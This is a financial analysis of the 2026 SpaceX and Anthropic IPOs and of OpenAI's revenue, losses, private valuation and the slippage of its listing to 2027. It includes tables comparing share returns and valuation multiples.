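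SpaceX's first lockup release came on August 6. The day before, Brown (2026) warned in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* that it could more than quadruple the number of tradable shares, but it multiplied that number by about 2.4. The freed shares were worth around $100 billion, which implies a price of roughly $110 each, well below the $135 that IPO investors had paid. Anyone who bought then did better than the funds that received allocations in June.

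SpaceX's shares recovered to about $148 by October 23, then fell to $134.72 by the end of the month, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). On November 27 they were at $127.44, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

SpaceX's share price in December is a poor measure of how investors feel about large IPOs, because the company might merge with Tesla, Musk's carmaker. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on December 3 that she was leading a committee to assess a deal, but that the companies had not reached an agreement and might never do so. SpaceX's shares fell more than 5% during trading the next day, to $131.29, 智通财经 reported.

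### Anthropic: below the offer price within a week, then far above it

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19, according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026), a German article. An investor who bought at that price had lost 13% by the end of the day. The shares fell to $73.85 the following week, 11% below the offer price and 34% below the first trade.

Anthropic's shares then rose 11% on November 27 and almost 16% on November 30 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). They closed that day at $106.45, their highest close so far (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), but the investor who bought at the open had still not broken even.

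By December 3, Anthropic's shares had risen for seven straight trading days and stood about 46% above the offer price. On the morning of December 4 they reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. They recovered and closed 4.1% higher (东方财富网's *周五热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026)), at about $126. Nvidia fell 7.8% that day, so investors weren't buying every AI-related stock.

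The wider market doesn't explain the rally either. 钛媒体 reported that the S&P 500 closed at 7,345 on November 30, 0.3% above its level the day before Anthropic began trading. Some of the buying may have come from traders preparing for Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. If so, part of the gain could disappear after that date, as it did for the smaller companies that Sammon and Murray studied.

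### What difference did an allocation make?

The table compares an investor who received shares at the offer price with one who bought at the first-day close. Several Anthropic prices are calculated from reported percentage changes, so they could be off by a few cents.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Bought at offer price | Bought at first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SpaceX** | | | |
| June 12 (close) | $161.11 | +19% | 0% |
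| Peak | Above $225 | At least +67% | At least +40% |
| Mid-July | About $135 | About 0% | −16% |
| October 30 | $134.72 | −0.2% | −16% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | −6% | −21% |
| December 4 (during trading) | $131.29 | −3% | −19% |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| November 19 (close) | $97 | +17% | 0% |
| Low in the next week | $73.85 | −11% | −24% |
| November 27 | $92 | +11% | −5% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +28% | +10% |
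| December 3 | $121 | +46% | +25% |
| December 4 (close) | $126 | +52% | +30% |

An investor who bought SpaceX at the $135 offer price will have 19% more than one who invested the same sum at the first-day close of $161.11, however the shares perform. Splitting money equally between the SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs at the offer prices would have returned about 25% by December 4, compared with about 6% at the first-day closes.

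But a fund can't count on earning the offer-price return on all the money it sets aside. It tends to receive few of the shares it orders when an IPO is popular and all of them when other investors stay away, which economists call the winner's curse. For example, if a fund orders $1 billion of shares in each of two IPOs, it might receive $100 million of the first, which rises 20%, and the full $1 billion of the second, which falls 10%. The two IPOs would return 5% on average, but the fund would lose $80 million.

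The fund could also have waited in both 2026 deals, because SpaceX traded at or below its offer price in July, August, October and November, and Anthropic did so within a week. This weakens the case for having cash ready on the first day, though only in hindsight. Many successful IPOs never return to their offer price, and a fund that waited to buy Anthropic at $70 would have missed the rally.

### Are ordinary IPOs a guide?

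Research on earlier IPOs found a similar difference between first-day and later returns. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), Jay Ritter studied US companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. He found that, from the first-day close to the third anniversary of listing, they returned substantially less than comparable companies that were already listed. Those that listed in years with many IPOs did worst. Ritter's explanation was that investors are sometimes too optimistic about young companies, and that companies choose those times to sell shares.

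The Renaissance IPO ETF provides more recent evidence. It buys large US companies soon after they list and drops them after three years, so it earns roughly what an investor without IPO allocations would. *SpaceX Raised $86 Billion and OpenAI Is Next* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the fund lost about 18% over the five years to late August 2026, while the S&P 500 rose by about 70%. But those five years began near the top of the 2021 IPO boom, which makes the fund look especially bad.

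The fund had also gained 18% since the start of 2026, which Fitzgerald links to the excitement around SpaceX. The latest holdings he could cite were from March, before SpaceX listed, and the largest were in companies such as the consumer health group Kenvue and the chip designer Arm, so the fund's gain is at most indirect evidence about giant IPOs.

Fitzgerald also warns that the IPO market has tended to cool when two or more companies that raised at least $10 billion fall below their offer prices within a month. Anthropic did fall below its offer price within a month, and SpaceX came close to doing so. But the US has had only a handful of IPOs that large, so the rule must be based on few cases.

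The main reason to be careful with all of this research is the difference in company size. Many of the companies in Ritter's sample were small and little known, and investors had few ways to check an optimistic story about them. Thousands of professionals have studied SpaceX and Anthropic, which should make large, lasting pricing mistakes less likely. But small companies also have more room to grow. Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion to rise tenfold from its offer price.

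Earlier large IPOs don't clearly show how these listings will turn out. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within four months of its 2012 IPO, but they passed the offer price again the following summer and later rose to several times that price. An investor who judged Facebook a failure after six months would have been wrong. SpaceX has traded for less time than that, and Anthropic for 11 days.

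### What can an OpenAI buyer learn from them?

SpaceX's business is less comparable to OpenAI's than Anthropic's is. *SpaceX's Cash Management Conundrum* (Daly, 2026) reports that Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, was its only profitable unit and had revenue of about $11.4 billion. OpenAI has no rocket or satellite business to support it if AI disappoints. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran told Daly that SpaceX's use of its cash amounted to "rounding errors in its valuation". That is not true of OpenAI, which wants to list largely because it needs the cash.

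SpaceX is more useful as a guide to how such a company's shares trade. If OpenAI also sells about 5% of its shares, its share price could swing as widely as SpaceX's did in the first weeks, whatever its accounts look like. OpenAI is also likely to issue more securities after it lists. The day after SpaceX's IPO settled, it announced that it would buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion in new shares, and within two weeks it had sold $25 billion of bonds.

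Anthropic sells much the same products as OpenAI to many of the same customers, so its listing is the closest available test of how investors might receive an OpenAI listing. Investors put more than $90 billion into Anthropic in a week when share prices were falling. They valued the company at about $2.3 trillion, or $126 a share, while OpenAI was struggling to raise money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

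That gap could mean that OpenAI would be a bargain at its private price. It could equally mean that investors expect Anthropic to take OpenAI's customers, which would make Anthropic's rally bad news for OpenAI. Investors can't tell which from the share price alone, and would learn more by comparing the companies' revenue and losses.

The end of Anthropic's lockup could also affect an OpenAI sale. If the lockup runs for the usual 180 days from pricing, it ends on May 17, 2027, within the period when OpenAI is reportedly aiming to list. Funds that want to own an AI developer might then choose between new OpenAI shares and a large supply of Anthropic shares from employees and early investors.

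## What do OpenAI's revenue and losses say about its price?

OpenAI took in $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so its costs were $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. It was asking private investors to value it at $1.25 trillion. Almost all of that price depends on what the company might earn around 2030.

### Which figures come from OpenAI?

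The best-sourced public figures come from Friar, the chief financial officer. On November 10 she said that third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion and that annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Business revenue had doubled in three months, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now made up half the total. These figures are consistent. If business and consumer revenue are now $5 billion each, the previous quarter's total was about $6.7 billion, which implies growth of about 50%.

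Forlini reports that unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan. OpenAI responded that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, but that period doesn't include October or November.

An earlier leak supports the 20% figure. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) says the press reported in October that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. If annualised revenue had grown at a constant percentage rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months, it would have reached $62.6 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that.

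| Figure | Reported in 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | November 10 | Friar, on the record |
| Annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, 20% under plan | Early December | Unnamed people, through the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion | Early December | *Financial Times* |
| Cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 | December 1 | Unnamed people, through *The Information* |
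| Revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 | December 1 | OpenAI's forecast to investors, through the press |
| Cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 | September | OpenAI presentation from July, through the *Financial Times* |
| Advertising revenue at a pace of $3 billion a year | Early December | Friar, at a public event |

Two months of flat revenue barely change the 2026 total. At a pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, and it expected close to $13 billion for the fourth quarter, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*.

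The shortfall in OpenAI's starting pace matters much more for 2027. To bring in $105 billion of revenue that year from an annualized pace of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 12% every month and finish the year at a pace of around $190 billion. If it had started at the $70 billion it had hoped for, growth of less than 7% a month would have been enough.

### How annualised revenue misleads

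OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the company adds what it makes from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of what customers will spend on usage, based on recent data.

Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and businesses paid $100 million to use its models in September. Its annualised revenue is $2.4 billion from subscriptions plus $1.2 billion from usage, or $3.6 billion. That will match the coming year's revenue only if new subscribers replace those who leave and businesses keep using the models at September's rate. If $30 million of the usage came from a bank's one-off project, the calculation counts the project 12 times and overstates the year's revenue by $330 million.

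OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ad revenue had reached a pace of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December Friar put the pace at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. 虎嗅网 explains that the $3 billion figure annualizes ad revenue from Cyber Monday alone, which fell on November 30 and is one of the biggest online shopping days in the US.

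A pace of $3 billion a year is $8.2 million a day, and a pace of $2 billion a year is $5.5 million a day. The extra $1 billion therefore comes from multiplying a single Monday's additional $2.7 million in sales by 365. If advertisers went back to their earlier spending on Tuesday, OpenAI gained only $2.7 million.

The measure can also understate the revenue of a company that is growing fast. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion, because revenue was much higher in September than in July. Both figures are correct, but a price of $1.25 trillion is 31 times the $40 billion figure and 25 times the higher one.

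Press accounts add further errors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the $50 billion pace as 77% higher than a year earlier, which implies a pace of $28 billion in September 2025. But *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 2.6 times the previous year's. That puts the 2025 quarter at under $4 billion, or about $15 billion a year, so the 77% figure must compare two different things.

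### Losses and cash burn

OpenAI's third-quarter loss has been reported as both about $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculated the lower figure from profit margins in the *Wall Street Journal*. The higher figure includes pay in shares, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). If that is the only difference, OpenAI gave its staff about $2.6 billion of shares in three months. Paying staff in shares costs no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stakes, so a buyer should count it.

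The adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, though it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.24 of new costs for each new dollar of revenue. Some of those costs were for training models that OpenAI hadn't yet sold. The leaked figures don't separate them from the cost of serving customers, so they don't show whether the company loses money on its current products or only on preparing the next ones.

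Cash burn can differ from the operating loss because it excludes pay in shares and includes money spent on equipment or paid in advance. According to 杨, OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $25 billion for 2026. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so to reach $45 billion for the year it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to deals for computing power and to hardware, including OpenAI's own AI chip, Jalapeño, and a consumer device.

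The forecast for OpenAI's cash burn rose by $20 billion during the year, while the revenue forecast rose by about $5 billion, 虎嗅网 reports. The higher spending could still pay off if it buys computing power that customers use in 2027. That is presumably why OpenAI expects cash burn to fall slightly next year, to $40 billion, while revenue triples. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed on plan, the company would burn about $75 billion.

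### What has OpenAI promised to spend on computing?

Several large figures for OpenAI's computing costs measure different things, and two of them are plans. In February the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of total computing spending by 2030, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports that the company's July presentation forecast $856 billion by the end of 2030.

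*The Information* reported in July that OpenAI had commitments for chips and data centres worth more than $665 billion, as Deutscher notes, and 杨 gives a company estimate of about $750 billion for its computing deals to 2030. The largest known contract is with the software and cloud company Oracle, for about $300 billion. How binding the deals are matters more than their exact total, because any that OpenAI can't postpone or cancel are closer to debts than plans. The S-1 should show how binding they are.

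In the July presentation, OpenAI also forecast total revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than it expected to spend on computing. Adding the forecast cash burn of $278 billion to revenue gives total spending of about $1.12 trillion, 77% of it on computing.

These forecasts give a rough idea of how much more money OpenAI needs to raise. If the five-year total holds, and the company burns $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, it will burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. The $130 billion that Forlini's source said was on its balance sheet would fall to about $90 billion by the end of 2027, and OpenAI would run out of cash during 2029. (The *Financial Times* said 2028, but it counted only the $122 billion raised in March.) OpenAI would need at least $100 billion more to reach the end of 2030, even without keeping any reserve. An IPO of $60 billion, the size reported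 in the summer, would cover a little over half of that.

### The price in private rounds

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March includes the $122 billion that investors put in, so the company was valued at $730 billion just before the investment. Reports often mix the two kinds of valuation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, calls $1.5 trillion roughly double the last price, comparing it with the $730 billion. At $1.5 trillion, someone who invested in March would have a paper gain of 76%.

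Investors opened the talks in September by offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, and pointed to demand for its new models and its coding tool, Codex. By the end of the month it was asking for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Some investors resisted, and on October 22 the press reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation, not including the new money, to $1.25 trillion, 4% above the investors' first offer.

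OpenAI then also cut the amount to $20 billion because interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Reports disagree on how much investors have paid. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Deutscher, investors wired $11 billion on November 6 and could send up to $9 billion more. Other accounts put the total at $15 billion. Both could be true if another $4 billion came in later, or if the larger sum includes money promised but not yet paid. The $11 billion is the safer figure because it refers to cash transferred on a known day. Either figure leaves the round short of its reduced target a month after investors began to pay.

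Investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with Coatue, a US investment firm, while OpenAI was negotiating to get more computing capacity from the Emirates. Like the suppliers that bought Anthropic's shares, the Emirati investors may have had reasons besides OpenAI's finances to accept the price.

### How does the price compare with Anthropic's?

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in its prospectus, according to 孙. 虎嗅网 reports that its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October. The table shows Anthropic's value at the offer price of $83 a share and at the December 4 price of $126.

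| | OpenAI, private round | Anthropic at $83 | Anthropic at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) | $81 billion (October) |
| Value divided by annualised revenue | 25 | 18.5 | 28 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Value divided by that figure | 31 | 22 | 34 |
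| Operating loss per dollar of third-quarter revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

OpenAI would be worth about $1.4 trillion at Anthropic's December multiple of annualised revenue, and about $925 billion at the multiple investors paid in Anthropic's IPO. That difference comes from two weeks of movement in Anthropic's share price, so its multiple is an unreliable basis for valuing other companies.

Valuing OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic would also be generous, whether a buyer looks at losses or recent growth. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨, while OpenAI burned cash quickly. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, but in October Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's did not grow.

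The gap may be narrower than the table shows, because the two companies may count revenue differently. A company that sells through a cloud provider can count the customer's whole payment as revenue, or only what remains after the provider's cut. Deutscher describes OpenAI's $50 billion as a net figure. If Anthropic counts more of its sales in full, the table makes Anthropic's shares look cheaper than they are. Buyers will be able to check this once both companies publish audited accounts.

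An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that the two companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", Dina reports. The same article valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, or about $78 a share, using a late November price that was out of date within days. By December 4 Anthropic's stock market value was over 80% higher than OpenAI's private valuation, in line with that investor's view.

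### What would have to be true in 2030?

A company that loses money has no profit to value, so a buyer has to guess at a later year and work backwards. The sum below uses 2030, the last year in OpenAI's July forecast. It values OpenAI at the end of 2026 like this:

Value today = 2030 revenue × profit margin × 25 × 0.9 ÷ 1.1⁴

The profit margin is the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. The 25 is the number of dollars investors might pay for each dollar of yearly profit, close to what they paid for Alphabet at the end of 2024. The 0.9 is about the share of the company that today's owners might hold in 2030 if OpenAI raises the missing $100 billion by selling shares and keeps paying staff partly in shares. Dividing by 1.1 four times gives the buyer a return of 10% a year.

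| Revenue in 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 | 10% margin | 20% margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 55% | $0.31 trillion | $0.61 trillion | $0.92 trillion |
| $350 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | 78% | $0.54 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
| $500 billion | 94% | $0.77 trillion | $1.54 trillion | $2.31 trillion |

If OpenAI meets its own revenue forecast, it needs a profit margin of about 23% to justify a price of $1.25 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent, kept $100 billion of its $350 billion revenue as profit in 2024, a margin of 29%. To justify the price, OpenAI would therefore have to be nearly as good a business in 2030 as Alphabet was in 2024. Google took 26 years to reach that point, while OpenAI would reach it eight years after launching ChatGPT.

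The profit margin OpenAI would need depends heavily on the assumption that investors will pay 25 times profit. If OpenAI were still growing fast in 2030, they might pay 40 times profit, and a margin of 14.5% would be enough. If growth had slowed and they paid 15 times, the company would need a margin of 39%, which very few companies of that size have ever had.

OpenAI's costs would have to fall a long way relative to revenue for it to earn an after-tax margin of 23%. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, that margin allows about 71 cents of costs per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's July forecast shows it spending an average of $1.33 per dollar of revenue from 2026 to 2030. The early years raise that average, so the forecast doesn't rule out a profit in 2030, but it leaves little time to become profitable.

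Whether OpenAI can reach $350 billion in revenue depends heavily on 2027. If revenue does triple to $105 billion that year, it would then have to grow 49% a year for three years. If it only doubles to $70 billion, it would have to grow 71% a year over the same period, and few companies that large have managed half that rate.

### The case for paying it

OpenAI recently recovered from a slowdown. Revenue grew only 17% in the second quarter, then nearly 50% in the third, its best quarter of the year, after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Deutscher reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, openly called the first half of the year slow. The two flat months that followed one disappointing model, GPT-6.2, could also prove temporary.

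OpenAI also has more customers than any rival has reported. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users on December 2. In the third quarter, it added about 22 million paying users and 200 million free users, according to 孙. If consumer revenue was about $5 billion that quarter, each paying user brought in around $19 a month. About one in 12 weekly users pays, which leaves more than a billion people to whom OpenAI can sell subscriptions or show ads.

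The advertising business is young and growing quickly, though the Cyber Monday figure makes it look stronger than it is. The number of advertisers rose from 60,000 on October 7 to 100,000 two weeks later, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026). MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) describes a scenario from the research firm New Street in which ads bring in more than $100 billion a year within four years. That would be about $90 for each of 1.1 billion free users. Meta made about $48 per daily user from ads in 2024, so OpenAI would need either many more users or better ads. Its ads could be better because people often tell ChatGPT exactly what they want to buy.

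Business customers are the largest opportunity. Friar credited the third-quarter growth to products for coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's engineers used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI hasn't given a revenue figure for these products, so investors can't yet value them. Friar also said that an exclusive cloud contract with Microsoft had held the company back, and that she expected sales through other cloud providers to contribute strongly in 2027. OpenAI began selling its business version of ChatGPT through Amazon's cloud marketplace on November 9.

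Three times as many subscribers at $19 a month would bring in nearly $70 billion a year, and New Street's scenario, the most hopeful for advertising, adds $100 billion from ads. The remaining $180 billion of the $350 billion forecast for 2030 would have to come from businesses, which were paying OpenAI about $20 billion a year in the third quarter. Even in that scenario, the price depends on business revenue growing about ninefold.

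### The case against

OpenAI faces its strongest competition in sales to businesses. Anthropic's prospectus lists more than 1,900 customers that each spent over $1 million in the year to September, according to 虎嗅网. A company that starts by using AI to help its programmers can increase its spending many times over, while a person with a $20 subscription pays the same however much they use it. Heavier users may cost OpenAI money, since every answer takes computing power.

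Customers who pay by usage can also leave quickly. In the week to December 3, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% at the same point after its release. These figures exaggerate the problem, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch and ChatGPT subscribers aren't counted. But the lower share is consistent with the flat revenue reported by the *Journal*, and it suggests that OpenAI has to win part of its income again with each new model.

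Prices are falling as well. Google launched a Gemini 4 model at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to 孙. Cheaper models help attract customers, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists price cuts among the reasons for the third-quarter recovery. But when the price drops to a fifth, usage has to grow fivefold to keep revenue level, unless customers choose the more expensive model. Falling prices like these make a margin of 23% hard to reach.

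Slower growth would also make the spending harder to finance. OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed or given guarantees on the assumption that it will pay them. Oracle has taken on large debts to build data centres for OpenAI, and the cost of insuring those debts against default hit a record on December 4. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is to rent. If lenders become more cautious, OpenAI might have to pay for computing power earlier, or use less and fall further behind.

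Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves soon, Dina reports. On the assumptions above, even a fund manager who expects OpenAI's revenue to grow sevenfold in four years, to $250 billion in 2030, with a margin of 20%, would pay about $770 billion. That is less than investors paid in March.

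## Why did the listing slip from 2026 to 2027?

In May 2026, people close to OpenAI told reporters that the company might list as early as September. By December, the press expected a listing in the first half of 2027. OpenAI had never announced a date, so it never formally postponed one. The plan changed in the accounts that insiders and advisers gave reporters, mostly anonymously. Their explanations include a poor market, a price that Altman refused to accept, finances that were not ready, plentiful private money and concern about AI safety.

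### How the expected date moved

The $1 trillion target and the 2027 date both go back to October 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cited three unnamed people, who said that OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026 and raise at least $60 billion. They said Friar had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, but some advisers expected it to list around late 2026. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "could not possibly have set a date". Altman said on a livestream that week that an IPO was the most likely path because of how much capital the company would need.

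Altman sounded less keen in December. He said on a podcast that his excitement about running a public company was "0%" and that he didn't know whether OpenAI would list in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). Six weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, had opened informal talks with banks and had hired finance executives (Fortune, 2026).

Friar apparently still had doubts. In April, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that she had told colleagues OpenAI would not be ready to list in 2026. Notebookcheck noted that Reuters could not verify this. That spring, in *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait*, PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, also called a 2026 listing unrealistic and thought mid- to late 2027 more likely.

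Rumours of an early listing peaked on May 20, two days after OpenAI defeated a lawsuit by Musk that had put its restructuring in doubt. The *Journal* was the first to report that a filing was near. Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), then cited one unnamed source who said the listing could come as early as September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) also cited one unnamed source, who expected a filing as soon as that Friday and a listing in the autumn. Isaac and Metz cited two people in their *New York Times* article, *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it regularly looked at its strategic options.

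When OpenAI announced its filing on June 8, it warned that a listing "may be a while". Altman told staff the same day that he expected one "within the next year", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026), which cited *The Information*.

On June 25 the *New York Times*, again citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) shows that Bloomberg's story that evening repeated the *Times* report. Bloomberg published its own report the next day.

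In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview published on September 12, saying "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Estrada called this the first on-the-record confirmation and wrote that the IPO might come in 2027 or later.

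On December 1, EconoTimes reported the current target, the first half of 2027, under a headline about a delay. But investors already expected a 2027 listing after what Friar and Altman had said, and the target is early in that year.

### OpenAI's account

Altman cited safety as his reason for ruling out 2026. He told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company felt no pressure to do so. He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would require, and how the industry and governments could work together.

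He gave the interview just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over safety and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Estrada reports that calls to slow AI development followed. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, also linked his comments in the interview to the growing alarm.

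Altman had offered a related reason three months earlier, when he told staff in his June 8 message that OpenAI might do better to delay if its AI came close to creating new AI on its own, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports* (Babu, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he wrote that the world might change in surprising ways and that there might be good reasons to be private while it did. He sent the message four days before SpaceX's shares began trading and 17 days before the *Times* reported the delay, so he can't have invented the argument to explain away a weak market.

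Friar's remarks also give OpenAI's account some support. In August she said that listing sooner would depend on growth, and on September 8 she told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualised revenue had risen 20% between June and July. Altman ruled out 2026 three days later. Something other than slow growth must have influenced the decision, and it may have been safety.

The main difficulty is that Anthropic faced the same public alarm, and had also lost Coxon, yet it published its prospectus six weeks later and listed in November. OpenAI may judge its situation differently. Altman also hasn't said what has to happen before OpenAI can go ahead, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a listing in, say, April would mean that it had dealt with the safety problem or had stopped waiting for a solution.

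### The doubters' account

The sceptics think OpenAI waited because it could not get the price it wanted. According to the *Times* report, which Quartz (2026) summarises, advisers told Altman in June that OpenAI could wait until 2027 and seek a $1 trillion valuation, or list sooner and accept less. He called any cut to the $1 trillion a nonstarter.

Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, makes the fullest case for this view in *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion*, pointing out that by late June OpenAI had won the Musk lawsuit, hired its banks and submitted its draft. Only the price was unsettled, and Rolfes argues that a company that expected to get $1 trillion would have gone ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* was sceptical even before the *Times* report, noting that Altman had good reason to wait because Anthropic was growing faster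 and OpenAI was burning cash.

Friar had already favoured 2027 for eight months when SpaceX's shares fell in June, so the fall, supposedly the deciding factor, can at most have strengthened a case that she was already making. The shares closed at about $153 on June 25, down from a closing peak of $202 a week earlier, and advisers doubted that small investors would welcome another large, expensive company. But $153 was still 13% above the offer price, so the funds that had received allocations had made a gain.

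Rolfes treats the advisers' choice as the nearest thing to a real test of demand, but the advisers were giving a professional opinion about what buyers would pay, without any orders to go on. As of late June, OpenAI had held no pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

The arithmetic also makes Altman's refusal a little odd. To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 6% of the company at a $1 trillion valuation, or 7% at March's $852 billion. Holding out for the full price would let existing owners keep about one percentage point more of the company. If price was the reason, Altman was probably thinking beyond this one sale, since a low first price would also affect later fundraising and the value of employees' shares.

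The price explanation fits June better than September. The private investors' offer of $1.2 trillion, reported within days of Altman's interview, was well above his supposed minimum. OpenAI may have doubted that public investors would match it, or the minimum may have risen.

OpenAI's revenue also caught up faster than Rolfes expected. In July he calculated that, at Anthropic's multiple of revenue, OpenAI would need annualised revenue of $49 billion to be worth $1 trillion, which meant nearly doubling its revenue within 12 to 18 months. It reached about $50 billion by the end of September. OpenAI still didn't reconsider a 2026 listing, although Anthropic's timetable suggests that OpenAI could have published a prospectus in October and listed before the end of the year. Rolfes could reply that OpenAI couldn't have got a good price anyway, because technology shares fell in November and its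 private round attracted too few investors.

### Was OpenAI ready, and could it afford to wait?

OpenAI may simply have had too much work left to do before it could list. *The Information* attributed Friar's doubts partly to the procedures and organisation a listed company needs, and partly to the risk in OpenAI's spending commitments. The critic Ed Zitron adds that she had not reported directly to Altman since August 2025, which is unusual for a finance chief. PitchBook's spring note also mentioned several missed monthly revenue targets.

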